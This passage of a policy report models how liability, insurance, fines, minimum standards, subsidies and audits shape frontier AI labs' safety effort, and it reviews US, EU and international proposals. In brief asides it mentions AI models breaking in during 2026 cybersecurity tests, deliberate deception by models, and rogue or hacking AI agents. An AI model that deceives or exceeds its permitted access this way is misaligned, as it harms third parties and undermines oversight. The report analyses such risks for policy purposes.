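Under best shot, charging every lab has a worse drawback, because the labs may not know which of them will act. If they choose at random, as in the earlier example of two such labs, they spend 14.9 units in total on average and still leave a 0.3% risk. A penalty on A alone reduces the risk to 0.1% for 6.9 units. It also stops A from relying on B's 2.3 units, which would leave a 10% risk, because cutting that risk to 0.1% is now worth 99 to A.

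### Why weakest link needs a negligence rule

Under weakest link, the optimum is 5.8 units from each lab, which leaves a 0.3% risk. Strict liability for all the harm to others could push the labs past that point. Each lab would weigh the whole loss of 1,000 against its own cost of 1 per unit, even though raising the minimum by one unit costs the three labs 3 in total. The labs would therefore be willing to match one another up to 6.9 units.

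A smaller penalty corrects this. If V is the labs' combined stake and W the public's, lab i should face

fᵢ = (its share of the labs' combined unit costs) × (V + W) − vᵢ.

This gives penalties of 313 for A, 323 for B and 329 for C, which add up to 966, exactly the public's loss. To calculate them, a court must know each lab's costs and how much it values safety. Even then, the penalties don't guarantee any effort. A lab that expects a rival to do nothing will also do nothing, because it cannot prevent the disaster and will owe the penalty whatever it does.

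A negligence rule avoids both problems. Suppose a lab that supplies at least 5.8 units owes nothing after a disaster, while a lab that supplies less owes the full harm to others. If C expects its rivals to do nothing, it will spend 5.8 and owe nothing rather than do nothing and owe 996. A and B also spend 5.8, whatever they expect of one another.

| Penalty after a disaster | Levels of effort at which the labs could settle |
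|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1.4 units each |
| Full harm to others, from every lab | 0 to 6.9 |
| 313 from A, 323 from B, 329 from C | 0 to 5.8 |
| Full harm to others, only from labs below 5.8 units | 5.8 |

The rule works because a lab's liability depends on its own care, which it controls, and not just on the joint outcome. The result also depends heavily on the level of care the court requires. If a court set it at 3 units, all three labs would stop there and leave a 5% risk. Even if the court set the correct level, C would do better to leave the industry than to meet it.

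### When each lab can cause the disaster

Strict liability works much better when labs fail independently. Suppose again that each lab has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it makes no effort, and that each unit of effort removes about 63% of its remaining risk. Without penalties, A makes 1.0 unit of effort, B makes 0.4 and C makes none, so the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 36%.

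Now suppose a lab whose system causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened must pay for all the harm to others. Its condition for stopping changes from mᵢ × S × vᵢ = cᵢ to

mᵢ × S × (vᵢ + fᵢ) = cᵢ.

Since vᵢ + fᵢ equals V + W, this is the condition for the social optimum. Each lab supplies 5.3 units, and the joint risk falls to 0.3%. The court needs to know whose system caused the disaster, but not how much care was right or what it cost.

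If nobody can tell which lab was responsible, the labs might split the public's loss equally. Each would then count only about a third of the harm it could cause, and the joint risk would be 0.9%. If courts could identify the responsible lab half the time, they could restore the incentive for safety by doubling the penalty, provided the lab could pay it.

Attribution is probably easiest for fraud and hacking done through a lab's own service, which can leave records of what the model did. It could be much harder for a biological weapon whose maker consulted several models. Even when the model is known, few precedents establish who must pay for damage by a rogue agent or how careful developers must be, according to Eastland.

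Better records would help under either kind of liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses cases from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability and makes oversight possible. But a careless developer has good reason to keep poor records unless the law requires good ones or courts treat missing records as evidence against it.

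### A bill larger than the company

All these penalties depend on the lab's ability to pay. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full.

Suppose each of the three labs has only 100 to lose in a disaster, including its own direct losses. A penalty of 1,000 then deters a lab no more than one that takes everything it has. Under independent failures, each lab supplies 3.0 units of safety effort instead of the 5.3 it would supply if it could pay the full penalty, and the joint risk is 3.0% instead of 0.3%. The risk would stay at 3.0% however much the public stood to lose, as in the earlier example of labs that valued safety at 100, so liability falls further short of what is needed as the stakes rise.

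A negligence rule gets more safety effort than strict liability from a lab with limited assets, because a lab that meets the standard owes nothing if a disaster happens. With 100 to lose, A would meet a standard of up to about 3.9 units, which lowers its own chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.4%. It would ignore a standard of 5.3 units and risk being held liable.

A company also stands to lose its future profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing them can even lead a company to take too much care, if it mainly fears that an accident will bankrupt it. If it mainly fears bankruptcy from poor sales, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. A lab that must win customers quickly to survive seems closer to the second case.

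### Compulsory insurance

The government could require a lab to insure the part of the harm it cannot pay for. The lab still could not lose more than it owns in a disaster, but it would pay for the risk in advance through premiums. Whether this makes the lab more careful depends on what the insurer can observe about its safety practices.

In the table, lab A would lose 20 directly in a disaster and owe another 80 in damages. The table assumes that A's rivals are safe and that insurers charge the expected cost of claims. A flat premium stays the same however careful A is.

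| Insurance | A's effort | Chance that A causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 units | 1% |
| All harm to others, premium falls as A takes more care | 5.3 | 0.1% |
| All harm to others, flat premium | 1.4 | 5% |
| Only harm above the first 80, flat premium | 3.0 | 1% |

When the premium depends on how much care A takes, A takes the optimal amount and pays a premium of about 1. A flat premium makes A five times as dangerous as it would be without insurance, because the insurer covers even the 80 that A could have paid itself. The fair premium would then be 49. This weaker incentive to take care is called moral hazard, and it is the main reason to doubt that insurance prevents harm.

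*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, examines when insurers reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Trout argues that insurers can improve on liability only where something else already distorts companies' incentives. Frontier AI has several such distortions, including limited assets, a race for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout.

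Insurers also have more to correct when accidents harm outsiders than when they harm customers, because outsiders can't put pressure on the company the way customers can, by no longer buying a product they learn is dangerous.

Insurers have a mixed record in other industries. Trout cites studies that found strong evidence that companies took less care when they could not pay for environmental damage, and evidence that compulsory insurance reduced this problem. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But insurers elsewhere have underpriced policies to win business, and some have encouraged clients to hide information.

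Trout recommends requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. One specialised insurer would cover all of these developers, ideally a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. The law would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer. Trout thinks a broad requirement that also covered routine risks would be worse.

With no competitors, a single insurer would not have to relax its conditions to keep clients. It would also not care which lab won the race, so it could insist on a minimum level of safety from all of them. Premiums alone would not ensure that minimum. Trout points out that even perfectly accurate premiums leave a company with the same trade-off between speed and safety as liability it could pay in full.

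Pricing the risk would be hard. Suppose an insurer watches three labs for ten years. If each lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 74%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 97%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which rate is right, and the insurer would have to rely on inspections and smaller incidents.

The insurer could also run out of money. If three labs each put in 100, the pool could cover only 300 of a loss of 1,000, and Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Governments often end up paying the rest. The United States explicitly backed nuclear power and terrorism insurance, which drew in more private cover, but Trout notes that it charged essentially flat rates without trying to adjust them for risk. The same arrangement for AI would bring back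 the problem in the table's third row.

Trout also finds that insurance works best with liability that doesn't depend on fault, because companies then have fewer arguments against paying. This conflicts with the case for a negligence rule under weakest link. An insurer could partly reconcile the two by refusing to cover any lab below a set level of care. If the law barred uninsured labs from operating, that refusal would be as strong a threat as a negligence suit.

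Insurance still leaves a large gap for deliberate attacks. Trout's argument applies only to accidents, and attackers don't buy insurance for the harm they intend.

### Penalties before a disaster

Governments can also impose fines for near misses, incidents that could have become disasters but did not. Suppose there are 50 near misses for every disaster, and extra care reduces both by the same proportion. The penalty that A can't pay after a disaster is 900. A fine of 18 for each near miss has the same effect on A's effort, because 50 × 18 = 900, and A can easily pay it.

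This works only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. Otherwise, a lab could prevent the embarrassing small incidents and neglect the rare large ones. For example, fines for incidents like the break-ins during the 2026 cybersecurity tests might lead labs to train models to be less reckless without making deliberate deception less likely.

Fines for near misses also give labs a reason to hide them. If regulators discover only one in five unreported incidents, the fine for concealment must be more than 90 to make reporting worthwhile, but A has only 80. Small fines for reported incidents, or none, would make labs more willing to report but weaken their incentive to prevent incidents. According to Eastland, the Trump administration's AI task force warned companies in October that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It did not say what would happen if they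 failed to do so.

Alternatively, a government can set a rule in advance and fine any lab that breaks it, whether or not anything goes wrong. If A cuts its effort from 5.3 units to 3.0, it saves 2.3 but its expected losses rise by 0.9, for a net gain of 1.4. With a 50% chance of detection, any fine above 2.8 makes the cut unprofitable. Such a fine can be a tiny fraction of the losses from a disaster, so a lab with limited assets could still pay it. The hard part is then deciding what the rule should require and checking that labs obey it.

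Even these modest fines may exceed what American law allows. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, state laws on frontier models cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million, while a federal draft from June 2026 would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. If a unit of effort in this example stands for $1 billion, the necessary fine is $2.8 billion, about a thousand times the highest state cap. Under the federal draft, the maximum fine for a single violation lasting a year would be $365 million, which would deter a lab only if inspectors were likely to find the violation or the lab committed several at once.

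### Proposals in the United States

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to make AI developers liable, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability is close to the charge that suits independent failures, because each lab would be liable for what its own system does.

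In addition to lawsuits, the draft would add civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. States could adopt stronger protections. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

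Other proposals would make it easier to sue. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would do this for third parties harmed by AI. The Act could help with diffuse harms, whose victims often cannot afford to prove how a model failed, but it would not give a lab enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted two model bills for US states. One imposes strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm, so victims do not have to prove negligence or a defect. It also prevents developers from passing the cost to others by contract, because a lab that can pass it on has little reason to take more care.

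The other model bill treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share depending on its contribution to the harm. This would help a victim who cannot tell whether to blame the developer or the company that used the model, but not a court trying to decide which of several rival labs supplied the model.

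In September, Senate negotiators were working on a version closer to negligence. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care suits weakest-link risks if courts or regulators specify how much care it requires. If they judge each lab by what its competitors usually do, every lab can be careless without being legally negligent.

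A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply civil and criminal liability to both the developers and the operators of AI agents involved in hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The threat of prison can deter managers even when their company has no money left to pay damages. Criminal penalties could also discourage a lab from reporting an incident that might lead to a prosecution.

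Senator Cynthia Lummis took nearly the opposite approach in the RISE Act of 2025. According to VentureBeat (2025), the bill would shield developers from liability if they were open about how they trained and specified their AI models. In the model, this resembles a negligence rule that requires only disclosure. The bill would produce some of the records that courts and insurers need, but a lab that had disclosed everything would have less to lose from an unsafe system.

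## Minimum standards and help for labs that lag behind

Under a minimum standard, a regulator sets a level of safety effort or performance that every lab must meet. Fines and liability let each lab decide how careful to be and charge it for the consequences. How much a minimum standard lowers the risk depends on the aggregation rule and on whether the least careful labs can afford to comply.

### What a standard does under each rule

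Labs A, B and C value safety at 20, 10 and 4, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when all three must meet a minimum level of effort. Under independent failures, a lab that makes no effort has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so the columns start from different levels and only the changes within each column are worth comparing.

| Minimum effort at every lab | Weakest link, best equilibrium | Independent failures | Total effort | Best shot, A pays |
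|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 36% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 unit | 25% | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 units | 14% | 7.9% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 3 units | 5% | 3.0% | 0.01% | 5% |

Under weakest link, C would stop at 1.4 units without a standard, so any standard above that level alone determines the joint risk. A lower standard still helps because no lab has to fear that a rival will do nothing. In the matching game with choices from 1 to 7, a minimum of 4 would raise every player's guaranteed payoff from 0.7 to 1.0.

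In the total-effort case, a minimum standard of 1 unit per lab shifts work from A to B and C without changing the total. B and C each start supplying 1 unit, and A cuts back from 3.0 units to 1.0. A stricter standard lowers the risk, but the same amount of extra work by A alone would lower it just as much.

Under best shot, A goes on supplying 3.0 units and the work at B and C is wasted. A standard helps only if A would otherwise rely on B's 2.3 units. In that case, the standard makes A supply at least 2.0 units, and the extra safety from going on to 3.0 is then worth more to A than the extra effort.

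When labs fail independently, even a low standard helps, because B and C do so little without one. The standard also leads A to do slightly more, since its own care is worth more when its rivals are less likely to cause a disaster. If three labs have risks of 1%, 2% and 10%, a limit of 2% per lab lowers the joint risk from 12.7% to 4.9%. But the remaining risk grows with the number of labs. Ten labs that each just met the limit would have a joint risk of 18%, compared with 2% under weakest link. A regulator would therefore have to tighten the limit as more labs joined.

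A modest standard can also draw more effort from a lab that already meets it. In Arce and Sandler's weaker-link example with strong diminishing returns, one player supplies one unit and gets a payoff of 1, while the other supplies nothing and gets 3. If a regulator requires one unit from each, the first player gains by adding a second unit, which costs 2 and raises its benefit from 4 to 6.5. Without the other player's unit, a second unit would have raised its benefit only from 3 to 3.5. Total effort rises from one unit to three, and the payoffs rise to 2.5 for the first player and 4.5 for the other.

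Cost limits how strict a standard can be. If safety is a weakest-link good, lab C would lose money on any standard above 3.9 units, which leaves a 2% risk. The socially optimal standard, which takes the public's losses into account, is 5.8 units and leaves a 0.3% risk. If C shut down, the remaining labs could still meet this stricter standard, but if C moved to a country with no standard, the risk it poses would remain.

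### Paying the laggard

A careful lab could instead pay for some of a careless rival's safety measures. Under weakest link, A can gain from this because its own extra effort is useless while C lags behind. The table shows what happens if A tries to raise everyone to 2.3 units, the most that B will match.

| What A does for C | C's own effort | Chance of disaster | A's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
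| Nothing | 1.4 | 25% | 13.6 | 1.6 |
| Supplies 0.9 units, without conditions | 0.5 | 25% | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| Supplies all 2.3 units | 0 | 10% | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| Pays 60% of C's safety costs | 2.3 | 10% | 14.3 | 2.7 |
| Supplies 0.9 units if C keeps supplying 1.4 | 1.4 | 10% | 14.8 | 2.2 |

Unconditional help fails because C wants only 1.4 units in total and cuts its own work by the amount A supplies. A could do all of C's safety work, but that costs slightly more than it is worth to A. The last two arrangements succeed because C gets help only if it also makes an effort.

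An unconditional gift can work if the laggard is short of money rather than indifferent to safety. Suppose two labs have incomes of 12 and 4, and each lab's payoff is its other spending multiplied by the joint level of safety. Each is willing to spend up to half its income on safety. Under weakest link, the poorer lab spends 2 and the richer one matches it, so the payoffs are 20 and 4. If the richer lab gives the other 1.33 in cash, the poorer lab spends 2.67 on safety, and the payoffs rise to 21.3 and 7.1.

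The result is the same if the richer lab does 1.33 units of safety work for the poorer one instead of sending cash. The poorer lab then cuts its own effort from 2 to 1.33, and safety again reaches 2.67. So a gift of safety tools may raise safety by less than the full amount of the gift, because the recipient can spend less on its own tools and more on something else.

A can also gain from helping C when labs fail independently. C does no safety work in the earlier example, so it can't respond to A's help by cutting its own effort. If A pays for C's first unit of safety work, C's risk falls from 20% to 7% and the joint risk from 36% to about 26%. That is worth 2.0 to A and costs 1. Under total effort, A has no reason to pay C, because the same money does as much good when spent on A's own safety work.

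These sums leave out reasons for real labs to hesitate before subsidizing a rival's safety. A rival that saves money on safety can spend it on faster development, and in the 2023 model of industrial policy, a small subsidy to a lagging lab could raise the risk by making the race closer. Regular payments to careless labs would also give other labs a reason to appear careless.

Governments can spend less by combining payments with a standard. To get all three labs to provide 5.8 units voluntarily under weakest link, a government would have to pay between 94% and 99% of their safety costs, or 16.8 in total. If it required 5.8 units by law, A and B would still gain overall, and C would need a payment of only 1.8 to stay in business. But if C's products are worth less to society than its safety costs, it may be better to let C close.

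### How a weak standard can lower safety

A standard can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a case in which a provider builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and the companies bargain over how to divide the revenue. The provider then brings the model to a safety level b₀, and the specialist raises it to b₁. If either company walks away, both get nothing. In the simplest version, customers pay b₁ for the product, so safer products earn more. The provider's cost is b₀² and the specialist's is (b₁ − b₀)².

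Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the provider raises safety to 0.25, where the half unit of revenue it earns from another unit of safety equals the cost of that unit, 2b₀. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason. The table shows how various standards change these contributions.

| Standard | Safety from the provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
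|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A standard of 0.40 for the specialist lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The provider knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even if it starts from zero, so the provider does no safety work and still collects half the revenue. Without the standard, the specialist would raise safety to only 0.25 if the provider did nothing, and the provider would earn too little to make that worthwhile.

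If the companies split the revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 for the specialist makes the final product less safe. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by doing its share of the work. Above 0.50, the product becomes safer than it was without regulation, but the provider leaves the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak standard makes the product less safe.

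The last row shows that both companies can gain from regulation. A promise alone would not achieve this result, because once the provider had raised safety to 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its word and 0.31 by adding only 0.25 to safety. The standard holds the specialist to the agreement, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions of the game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak standards aimed mainly at the specialist backfired under all three bargaining methods they tried. In an example with three specialists, a standard that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

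The model applies best to everyday errors that either company can fix. A hospital can test a chatbot's medical advice, but it probably cannot remove dangerous biological knowledge from the underlying AI model. The model also leaves out harm to people who are not customers and assumes the regulator can enforce its standards perfectly. Still, it gives a good reason not to regulate the businesses that use AI while leaving out the labs that supply it.

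### Audits

A regulator can enforce a standard only if someone can check whether labs meet it. Outsiders can test some kinds of safety through a lab's public service, which is how FAR.AI checks labs against its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Checking the security of model weights, or how a lab uses a model internally, requires access to the company.

Audits can also help labs trust one another. Suppose three labs each value safety at 10 and face a weakest-link risk. If a lab thinks each rival has a 50% chance of matching its effort, it puts the chance that both will at 25% and supplies only 0.9 units. Now suppose auditors publish their findings, pass every lab that does its part, and catch 80% of those that don't. If both rivals pass, the chance that both are doing their part rises to 69%, and the lab supplies 1.9 units. If the auditors catch only half of the labs that fall short, the chance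 rises to 44%, and the lab supplies 1.5 units.

This benefit disappears if rivals never see the results, and it shrinks if auditors are lenient. A lab that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair. The veto that Anthropic held over METR's review, but did not use, raises a similar concern.

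### Whom the American rules reach

If safety depends on the weakest link, or if labs fail independently, a rule is most useful when it binds the least careful lab capable of causing a disaster. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does well on coverage. Leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it alongside President Trump in September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). SpaceX's AI division had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's July comparison. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Amazon has since released the best American open-weight model.

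The accord's requirements are much weaker. It asks each company for internal safety controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding", but the one-page text contains no penalties. It originally had no deadlines either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates the six companies accepted in December. By the end of the year, each is to set up a safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have put into force its own minimum standards for the controls, and should try to convene an independent committee of its board to check on progress.

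The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. More importantly, each company sets its own minimum standards. In the weakest-link example, C could adopt a standard of 1.4 units and pass its audit. The accord would make C's effort easier to check, but the effort wouldn't increase and the risk would stay at 25%.

International environmental treaties have often had the same weakness. Arce and Sandler point out that they tend to require what the signatories would have done anyway. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. When it was adopted, most signatories had already made the cut or were well on the way, and on average they had achieved two-thirds of the reduction before drafting began. Britain, whose situation was very different, did not sign.

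The accord could still lead to stronger rules, since its text suggests that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. A law would be easier to write once companies had auditors and written standards. But a law that simply adopted each company's own standard would require more of careful labs than of careless ones.

The government also has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release, under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the order sets a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. In September, advocacy groups complained in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework for these reviews was confidential, and asked the White House to publish it. A confidential review might catch a dangerous model, but it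 cannot reassure other labs that the model's developer is being careful.

The SAFE AI Act and the draft that senators negotiated in September would let the government block dangerous models, but neither is law. The government could use this power against a careless lab that refuses every voluntary commitment. But officials would have to recognise the danger in time, so the power works better alongside routine inspections than in place of them. Some states already have binding laws on frontier models, though the penalties are small.

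### Europe and the rest of the world

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a common standard. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, so American and Chinese labs must also meet them if they want European customers.

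The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $100 billion in revenue, 3% would be $3 billion, slightly more than the $2.8 billion needed to deter lab A in the earlier example. However, the Act does not set a maximum level of risk for all labs, so its strength depends on what European officials accept as adequate. It also gives them much less power over a lab that uses a dangerous model only internally in another country.

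No rule binds frontier labs in every country. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that national regulators inspect large data centres and assess the risks of major training runs. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor the national rules. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips, and a government could also deny large concentrations of chips to a company that broke its rules.

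Belfield's plan relies on the fact that suppliers can refuse to sell a careless country the chips it needs to produce AI, even though nobody can exclude that country from the benefits of a public good like a safer world. These suppliers have few competitors. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods covered by nuclear export controls have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

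The threat is weaker if a lab can build a dangerous model without many advanced chips, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would undermine the plan. Despite years of American restrictions on chip exports, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed model in December 2026. Chip controls may still limit how many copies of a model a country can run or how quickly it can train the next one. They would do little to stop the use of models whose weights are already public, because users elsewhere can run them on chips they already own.
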